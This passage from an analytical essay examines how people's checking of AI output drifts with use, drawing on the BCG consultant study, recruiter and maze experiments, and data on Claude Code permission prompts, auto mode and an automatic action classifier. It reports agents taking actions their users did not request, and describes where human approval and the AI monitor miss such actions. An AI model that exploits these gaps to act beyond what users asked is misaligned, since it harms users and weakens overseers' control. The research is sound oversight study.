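Ability is an obvious possible explanation for the centaurs' better results. Consultants who had answered the earlier, unaided exercise correctly were about 11 percentage points more likely to recommend the right brand. If stronger analysts preferred to work as centaurs, centaurs would have been more accurate even if their method made no difference. Causation could also run the other way, since a consultant who spotted the crucial detail in the interviews early had good reason to rely less on GPT-4.

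Candelon and colleagues recommend that companies encourage people to work as centaurs when accuracy is vital. This advice is sensible and fits what is known about relying on a system that makes mistakes. But if centaurs did well because they were better analysts, telling weaker analysts to imitate them may not help much. A direct test would randomly assign consultants to work as centaurs, cyborgs or self-automators and compare their answers.

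The prompting material may also have affected how participants chose to work with AI. Candelon and colleagues write that participants received no different instructions about this. But if the 244 are the two AI groups from the brand experiment, 125 of them had seen videos and documents on how to use AI effectively. That group worked faster, wrote more persuasive memos and was right less often, although the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups was only marginally significant. The material may have encouraged longer exchanges with GPT-4 or greater confidence in it. Because the material was randomly assigned, comparing the numbers of centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators in each group would show whether such training changes the way people work.

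The study also doesn't show that people move from one way of working to another, because it observed each consultant only once, on one task. A self-automator may have worked that way for months, or may have been tired that day and would have worked as a centaur for a real client. People also vary their approach by task. In I'd Rather Be Writing, a technical writer describes working mostly as a cyborg on documentation, but more like a centaur where AI does poorly, such as sorting bug reports. The 27% is therefore the share of performances on one task that researchers classed as self-automation, not the share of people with a settled habit, and the study didn't measure whether it is growing.

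Lifshitz nevertheless expects the figure to be higher in ordinary work. In Walsh's article on the three types, Lifshitz notes that the consultants were unusually diligent and motivated, focused on the task, and aware that researchers were watching. Lifshitz says people in many organisations already copy information into an AI system, modify the output slightly and paste it into their work. The experiment didn't reward speed, which supports this view because a worker with a long queue has more to gain from delegating than these consultants did.

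Some features of the experiment could have raised the 27% figure. The company was fictional, so a wrong recommendation could not hurt a client or embarrass the consultant in front of one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also describe a setting that strongly encouraged the use of AI, whereas many workers can choose whether to use it. Lifshitz's argument is plausible for routine office work, but for a consultant's advice to a paying client, 27% could as easily be too high.

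Lifshitz also says the researchers chose the name "self-automators" to warn people that working this way "over time… can lead to automation." This could mean that people delegate more and more until they no longer examine anything, or that people who only pass on an AI's work make their own jobs easy to automate. Testing either prediction would require records of the same people over months, such as the logs that exist for programmers who approve an AI agent's actions.

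The experiment suggests one reason a drift might occur. Consultants without AI spent about 38 minutes on the brand task, those with GPT-4 about 31, and those who also had the prompting material about 26. BCG didn't pay consultants for finishing sooner, and a poor result could cost them part of a bonus. More than a quarter of the AI users still handed over the whole task, which suggests that saving effort was attractive enough by itself.

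## When checking stops seeming worth the effort

Before the BCG experiment, Dell'Acqua studied whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to screen applicants for a software engineering job.

### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

Each recruiter decided which of 44 applicants to invite to an interview, based only on their mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

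A random quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The others saw recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate it was. They judged four applicants alone and eight with the algorithm, and learned after each decision whether it was correct. The results come from the last 32 applicants, for whom recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

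| Algorithm | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

(The figures add each algorithm's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without one.)

The evidence is weak for the experiment's best-known finding, that recruiters did better with the 75% algorithm than with the 85% one. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, which chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on a ten-point scale that also reflects recruiters' confidence, where they scored about 7.4 with the worse algorithm and 7.2 with the better one, but this difference is also borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 HBS AI Institute article looking back at the experiment,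 calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy finding.

The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about ten seconds longer on each applicant than anyone else, although they did not clearly open more sections of the applications. Those with the 85% algorithm spent about as long as those with no AI. The difference therefore arose because the worse algorithm increased the time people spent, perhaps because they had to weigh a doubtful recommendation against their own view.

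The extra time that recruiters spent with the 75% algorithm also fell during the experiment, from about 12 seconds in the first half of the scored applicants to about 8 in the second, while their advantage in accuracy stayed about the same. They may have grown tired, but they had apparently also learned to do the job with less effort.

### Why better AI can lower effort

Dell'Acqua explains the results with a mathematical model in which people rationally choose to check less. A recruiter sees the AI's signal and works out how likely the candidate is to be good. The recruiter can then act on that probability or investigate, which takes effort C and always reveals whether the candidate is good. If a correct decision is worth 1, investigating yields 1 − C, so the recruiter investigates only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C.

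Suppose that C is 0.1. If the AI leaves a recruiter 85% sure that a candidate is good, the recruiter investigates and always decides correctly. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 95% sure, the recruiter follows it and is wrong 5% of the time. The decisions are less accurate, but the recruiter is better off, with an expected value of 0.95 instead of the 0.90 from investigating. In this model, accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter always investigates, and when the AI is perfect, but it is lower in between.

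The model depends heavily on the assumption that effort leads to the right answer. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and argues that the same tension would exist if effort only made the right answer more likely. But the real recruiters were right 72% of the time on their own, so it is far from clear that more effort would have helped them improve on an algorithm that was right 85% of the time.

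In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. Recruiters given the 85% accurate algorithm rejected its recommendation for about a quarter of applicants, though it was wrong about only 15%, so many of their corrections must have been mistakes. Their accuracy would have been about ten percentage points higher if they had always followed it. Collins would therefore remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to keep them attentive.

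Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions said that the 85% algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to the wording as much as to the numbers. Collins is more confident about the finding about time.

### Changing the cost and the reward of checking

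Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI but not the difficulty of checking it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five online studies, with 731 participants, that varied the difficulty and the reward. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze after a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy without the AI. The researchers measured overreliance as how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

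Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when the mazes grew from 10 by 10 squares to 25 by 25. In 50 by 50 mazes, they accepted fewer if they could see the AI's route drawn on the maze, because they only had to look for where the line crossed a wall. The line made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") was laborious to follow, and people given one accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people given no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version.

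In the fourth study, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last study, participants had to give up some pay to see the AI's route. They gave up more when the maze was harder, and more for a drawn route than for a written one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is "a strategic choice", though people may weigh the effort of checking against its benefits without being aware of it. That makes it hard to attribute all unchecked errors to bias or excessive trust. Someone who accepts wrong answers may start checking when it becomes easier or when errors have more serious consequences.

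Mazes are unusually easy to check. A line through a wall is clearly an error, whereas someone can read a summary of a contract carefully and still miss an omission. The stakes were also low. The researchers deliberately gave no feedback in the main part of each study, so that participants' opinion of the AI would stay the same. Their results show how people respond to effort and reward at a given moment, but not how checking changes with experience.

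Rewards do not always work, either. People learning fractions in Maier and colleagues' experiment earned ten points for a correct answer if they used no AI or only general guidance, but one point if they had asked the assistant for the complete answer. With 704 participants, the researchers found no evidence that this scheme reduced requests for complete answers. Feedback on how much each learner had relied on the assistant, and what that meant for their skills, roughly halved the odds of such a request. These learners were deciding whether to practise, not whether to look for errors, but in either case people can only consider a drawback they notice.

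### A rule for when to check

The incentive argument can take the form of a simple rule. A user checks an output when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the output contains an error, and d is the chance that a check finds it. L is the loss the user bears if the error gets through, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. Dell'Acqua's algorithms changed p. A bigger maze raised c, a drawn route lowered it, and the larger bonus raised L.

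Suppose an analyst has an AI system write a summary every day. Checking a summary takes 3 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an error that gets through takes 60 minutes to correct. Checking a summary that contains an error therefore saves an average of 48 minutes of corrections, so checking every summary saves time overall only if more than 1 in 16 (6.25%) contains an error.

The analyst first expects an error in one summary in ten but is unsure of the rate. A Beta(1,9) prior, a standard way to represent such uncertainty, gives this expectation the same weight as ten past summaries of which one was wrong. If the analyst treats every summary that passes a check as correct, the estimated error rate after n clean checks is 1/(10 + n). After six checks it is 1/16, exactly the break-even point. After seven it is 1/17, or about 5.9%, and the analyst stops checking.

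A check misses one error in five, so passing it doesn't prove that a summary is correct. Treating every passed check as proof is a small mistake, which would lead an analyst to stop after seven clean checks instead of eight.

Whether an analyst keeps checking depends more on luck. Suppose the system makes an error in one summary in ten, so that checking is worthwhile. Each check then has an 8% chance of finding an error, and the chance of seven clean checks in a row is 0.92^7, or 56%. More than half of analysts would therefore stop after seven checks. Over the next hundred summaries, each would save 300 minutes of checking but lose, on average, 480 minutes to errors that checks would have found. An analyst who happened to find one error among the early summaries would keep checking until the 23rd.

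Once the analyst stops checking, the estimate stays at 1/17 because unchecked summaries provide no new evidence about the error rate. If the provider then replaced the model with a worse one, the analyst would have no reason to change their mind until an error caused visible trouble. The diabetes patient P9, for example, resumed checking after an insulin overdose. But people never learn about many of the errors they miss, and after a long run of success they may take the absence of visible problems as further proof that the system is reliable.

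The analyst may also become worse at checking. If a check now takes 5 minutes and finds only half of the errors, the analyst will resume checking only when p, the expected error rate, exceeds 16.7%. A rate of 10%, which used to justify checking every summary, no longer does. When p is between 6.25% and 16.7%, the analyst will check only if they have kept up the skill.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trap in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. They propose a "surrender threshold", beyond which disuse has weakened people's skills and habits so much that they struggle to take back control. Their evidence includes doctors who, after several months of working with AI, found growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they performed without it. People relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, so the paper does not claim that such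 losses are permanent, but someone who must take over in an emergency has no time to relearn. The threshold is a theoretical proposal, and nobody has yet measured where it lies.

So far L has counted only the hour the analyst loses to an error. Suppose an error wastes 600 minutes in total for everyone it affects, including colleagues who build on the summary and customers who receive bad advice. At the analyst's estimate of 1/17, a three-minute check would then save about 28 minutes on average, so checking was worthwhile for the group all along, even though it wasn't for the analyst.

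| Situation | d | L (minutes) | c (minutes) | Checking pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 60 | 3 | 6.25% |
| After loss of skill | 0.5 | 60 | 5 | 16.7% |
| Everyone's losses, skill intact | 0.8 | 600 | 3 | 0.625% |
| Everyone's losses, after loss of skill | 0.5 | 600 | 5 | 1.7% |

At each step, the analyst does what seems best for themselves given what they have seen, so the drift in this example involves neither laziness nor foolish trust in the system. Asking the analyst to be more careful would therefore change little unless it also changed one of the four quantities.

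### When less checking is right

The same rule can justify stopping. If the system makes an error in only one summary in a hundred, a hundred checks take 300 minutes and save the analyst 48. In that case, an analyst who stops after seven clean checks has made the right decision, but with little evidence for it.

The rule overstates the value of checking because it ignores the harm a check can do. People sometimes "correct" an answer that was right, as the recruiters did. If the analyst wrongly rejects 5% of correct summaries and wastes 20 minutes each time, the break-even point rises from 6.25% to about 8.2%.

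In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compiled the 106 experiments on which Afroogh and colleagues relied. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, but better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments resemble oversight in which a person decides whether to approve a machine's proposal.

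Two tasks from one of the experiments show how much depends on the person's own ability:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's accuracy and the interface were the same for both tasks. A person who stopped second-guessing the AI would have gained four percentage points on the hotel reviews and lost 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the algorithm. If so, a drop in logged checking would be weak evidence of whether decisions had become better or worse, unless one also knew how well the person and the AI each perform alone.

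Most of those experiments predate chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did a similar analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers acknowledge that their agents may have made errors, since they checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand.

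Both analyses support Collins's advice for tasks on which the AI is clearly better and all errors are equally serious. They are weaker evidence about the rare but very serious errors that concern Afroogh and colleagues, because an average can hide those. They also do not show whether people lose the ability to check, since the estimates do not cover learning or skill retention.

### When the AI alone does better

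*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, unrelated to effort, for why adding a person can make a good AI's results worse. In its model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues, some of which they share. The person then combines the two estimates as if they were independent. This mistake, known as correlation neglect, is like counting two newspaper reports as separate confirmations when both quote the same witness.

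The model measures how much information each estimate contains by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what was known beforehand, τH that of the person's information, and τA that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The average squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τH)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τA)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

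The term with λ is the loss caused by the overlap, both from clues that add nothing new and from the person's mistake of counting them twice.

When τ₀ = τH = 1 and the overlap is one half, the AI alone beats the person using it once the AI's precision passes about 1.41, the automation threshold. At a precision of 1.6, the average squared error is 0.500 for the person alone, 0.401 for the person with AI and 0.385 for the AI alone. The bank, hospital or employer would therefore do best to leave the person out.

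But a person who allowed properly for the overlap would do even better, reaching 0.375. In this model, a person who combines the information correctly never makes the result worse. The AI does better alone only because people misuse its advice, and better training or a clearer display of what is new in that advice would raise the threshold. Amin and colleagues still expect automation to do better eventually if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way.

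When a weak AI's information overlaps heavily with what people already know, its advice can leave them worse off than having no advice. In the example, if the AI drew three quarters of its clues from what the person already knew, its advice would help only if its precision were higher than the person's own, which is 1.

The model cannot explain why people stop checking, because it does not account for effort and assumes that the person looks at everything each time. The researchers leave repeated use to future work. The model does add a reason why d in the checking rule may be low even for a diligent user. A check that relies on the same material as the AI will often miss an error that comes from that material, as with the BCG consultants who asked GPT-4 to defend its own answer.

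### What separates efficient delegation from harmful drift

Checking less is efficient only under certain assumptions, and a user who saves effort has little reason to test them.

The user's estimate of the error rate has to be roughly right and stay that way. Seven checks that find no errors are weak evidence of a low error rate, and they apply only to the tasks and the model that the user had at the time. An analyst needs a new estimate after moving from summaries of annual reports to summaries of court rulings, or after the provider updates the model.

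Users must also notice missed errors soon enough to change their behaviour. Otherwise, someone who stops checking too early will not correct that mistake. The rule above leaves out the value of what a check reveals about the system. A user who looked further ahead would include it, and would check occasionally even when the immediate benefit did not justify the effort.

Checking less can be sensible for the user but harmful overall when others bear most of the loss from missed errors and the user doesn't take that loss into account. This can happen even if the user's beliefs are perfectly accurate.

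Finally, if anyone will need the user's skill again, the user has to keep it up in some other way. Bainbridge saw that this matters most for systems that rarely need human intervention.

It also matters whether the user's checks improve the result. If they do not, as with the hotel reviews, stopping them does no direct harm, though perhaps someone better qualified should be checking.

The diabetes patients and the bank's loan officer differ on nearly all of these points. A patient who stops pricking a finger personally suffers the consequences, often within hours, and can start again at once. If the officer stops reading the firms' accounts, a wrongly refused firm bears most of the loss, and the bank never finds out. The officer could keep approving letters for years, believing that nothing had gone wrong.

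## How programmers' approval of an AI agent changes with use

If people check less after a run of good results, the change should show up in the logs of coding agents, which may ask a programmer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Much of the published data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Approving, auto-approving and interrupting

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, edits one, runs the test again and perhaps installs a missing package. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and asks the programmer to approve or refuse the proposed action. New sessions started in this mode until August 2026.

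A programmer who *auto-approves* lets the agent's actions run without an approval prompt. Auto-approval can cover everything the agent does, or only one kind of action after the programmer chooses "don't ask again" or writes a standing rule.

*Interrupting* means stopping the agent while it works. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, and a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. An approver who switches to full auto-approval becomes roughly an observer on Feng and colleagues' scale, but with more control, because they can redirect the agent as well as shut it off.

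Programmers can also check the work by asking for a plan and sending it back with changes before the agent edits anything, and by reviewing the finished code.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved everything in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

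Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The change can be reasonable in programming, where people can test code and compare versions before releasing it. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving every action.

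A less favourable interpretation is that users replaced a check before each action with one that depends on noticing trouble in time. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Not every interruption catches an error, either. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everybody else, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

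The rise in interruptions may reflect longer turns, which contain more actions to interrupt, rather than closer attention. A user who has a 1% chance of stopping the agent after each action will interrupt about 5% of turns that contain five actions and about 11% of turns that contain twelve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports an average of five actions per turn for novices and twelve for experts. Expertise in a task differs from experience with Claude Code, but the same effect could occur if long-time users also give the agent longer jobs.

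Several other explanations are hard to separate from a change in habits:

- **Who stays.** The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start, while more sceptical people stopped using it.
- **Default settings.** Claude Code started everyone with manual approval. Some users may only have been slow to find the setting they would have preferred on the first day.
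- **Harder tasks.** Experienced users may attempt more difficult work, which needs more human input and so more interruptions.
- **Better models.** A more reliable agent needs less checking. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic also found that, in agents other companies run on its models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. These figures compare tasks at one time, so they don't show whether people's involvement changes with use. Approving every step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably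 lower.

### Whether other checks replace approval

Independent data offer some support for the idea that oversight moves elsewhere. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the code kept by developers rose from under 20% to over 50%. In the Claude Code sessions, the share of turns that users interrupted stayed stable over the same period, at between 3.5% and 5.2%. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because *SWE-chat* tracked changes over calendar time rather than with each user's experience.

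Users objected far more often than they interrupted. They corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent was writing everything. They were not accepting its output passively. But they could only object to faults they noticed, and a developer can object to a badly designed page without knowing what commands the agent ran to build it.

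In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who granted an agent more autonomy more often approved its actions without close review. These developers were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access, though they should have been if experienced users were only replacing close review with other precautions.

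Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Of the developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These figures are self-reported, and skipping close review can be sensible when an action is harmless.

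The best evidence that the same people's approval changes over time comes from reviews of finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. When the researchers divided the reviews into ten groups by experience, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so a general softening of standards seems unlikely to explain the rise.

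Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. This is weak evidence, since better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers did not directly measure the code's quality, and all the main agents received updates during the period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of habituation in code review, also found that reviewers' behaviour changed, but it did not find the decline in the language of their comments that earlier research had suggested.

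### Nearly every prompt approved, many plans rejected

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because an attentive programmer would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if those 97 were harmless.

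But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that they scrutinise plans more than single commands. The comparison is uneven because someone who rejects a plan may only want to improve it (the option on the screen is "keep planning"), whereas most commands are routine. Still, the contrast fits Anthropic's finding that in a typical session, users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. The cyborgs among the BCG consultants divided their work similarly.

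Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Almost all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit practically any command. 62% of users had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

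A tired programmer still sees an unusual request and might stop it, but one who has granted a broad standing permission never sees the requests it covers. A single click can therefore end the programmer's review of those requests for months. Standing permissions also affect the 97% figure, which covers only the prompts that users still receive. If people mainly waive the routine prompts, a larger share of the rest should deserve refusal.

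Programmers describe both fatigue and deliberate shortcuts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of working faster. Yet 76.6% said they check riskier requests, those to write, delete or gain extra privileges, more carefully. Salerno and colleagues advise software makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only mean that the user is tired.

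Even a programmer who reads every word of an approval prompt may be unable to judge it if it doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

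### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how well people review permission prompts. The testers knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not which behaviour mattered. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it, because only the prompt's text had changed.

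Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a separate AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), however long the session had lasted.

| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
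| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. If the testers had reviewed everything the check let through, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within a session cannot be the main problem. The fall from 17% to 5% in the share they didn't approve looks like approval fatigue, but some of it may also have come from differences between testers. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the number of prompts before the dangerous one. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, and the 5% figure would be partly due to their haste.

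The test setting probably made people less careful, because nobody stood to lose any work. A programmer with client data on the same computer has much more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew that their performance mattered to somebody, and they may have faced less time pressure than programmers at work, which could have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command without noticing, but weaker evidence that programmers miss 86% of such commands in their own projects.

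The kind of danger tested also matters, because an automatic check catches obviously dangerous commands more easily than actions whose safety depends on what the user wanted. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user intended. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the risk but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A fair comparison also needs false-alarm rates, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. That earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but Anthropic gives no matching figure for the testers.

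Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells the agent, built the automatic check and published the study in a product announcement, which also reports that business users of the check submit about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), an independent writer on AI tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests make people click without thinking and that an automatic check is a better solution. But Willison notes that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

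People did much better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. They saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, so their task was less tiring than the testers' and the prompts were easier to understand. Some of the actions were also mild enough that allowing them was a matter of preference, and 88% of these participants let the assistant phone the airport.

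In a second group, an AI model reviewed each action first and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of them. Referring a risky action to a person therefore helps only if that person judges it well when the prompt appears.

### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automatic check as an optional preview. Users could start a long task and leave while the check reviewed the agent's actions in their place. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

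On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Runs started by other software still begin in manual mode, and so do sessions in organisations that use a special configuration for US health-privacy law. Users can switch modes at any time, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

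Besides the tester study, Anthropic cites real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also exclude sessions the safety systems didn't flag.

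The argument for making auto mode the default is based on the average user. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand, and recommended it mainly for people who would otherwise skip the checks. As the default, auto mode reaches careful users too. Those who had already chosen another mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. New users who want to approve each action by hand have to know that Manual mode exists.

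Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on). It also warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

### Repaired oversight or completed drift

For programmers who were approving prompts without checking them carefully, auto mode probably makes harm rarer and less severe. But a second AI model now reviews most actions, so the agent may be safer without being under closer human oversight.

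The change also makes it harder to distinguish gradually losing control from deliberately giving it up. Many users stopped reading prompts while the rule still required their approval, and Anthropic changed the rule partly for that reason. It tested the replacement and announced the change publicly, so people can examine and dispute its reasons. However, Anthropic benefits when the agent works longer without interruption, and it made the choice for everyone who keeps the default.

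Programmers could use the attention they save to review plans and finished work, where they already object often, or to run more agents at once. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about business customers, that command-by-command oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. If programmers use the saved time to run more parallel sessions, they will have more finished code to check, and 69% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

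Auto mode may also weaken the oversight that comes from the agent's own questions. In February, Anthropic described these questions as an important safeguard and found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking, so users who no longer see permission prompts may also get fewer questions that would draw them back into the work.

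The default changed in August for Pro, Max and Team users but later for Enterprise customers. Anthropic could therefore compare interruptions, rejected plans and harmful actions in the two groups before and after August. This would help separate the effect of the default from the effect of experience, which was not possible with the February data.

Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes faces the difficulty that Bainbridge described. A programmer who follows it may see hardly any prompts for months, then switch to Manual mode for a risky change to a live payment system. The testers' results suggest that programmers may pay more attention to rare prompts than to the fiftieth of the day. But even early in their sessions, the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, and programmers who rarely review commands have little chance to improve.

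## Errors that users miss while feeling sure

Anthropic's 1,053 testers could see the dangerous command in the approval prompt. Faulty AI-written code can be harder to catch because it may run normally and pass the available tests. A *silent defect* is an error that causes no visible failure, so only inspection or a targeted test will find it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied how often programmers find silent defects, and how sure they feel when they miss them, in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026).

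### When users say they check

The researchers first interviewed eight students and four professionals who regularly used generative AI, and asked when they had accepted its output without much checking.

Most interviewees checked AI output as much as seemed worthwhile, which fits the incentive rule for checking. One would not use the output directly for high-priority work but readily accepted it when little was at stake. Another checked less when rushed, knowing that quality might suffer. A third checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

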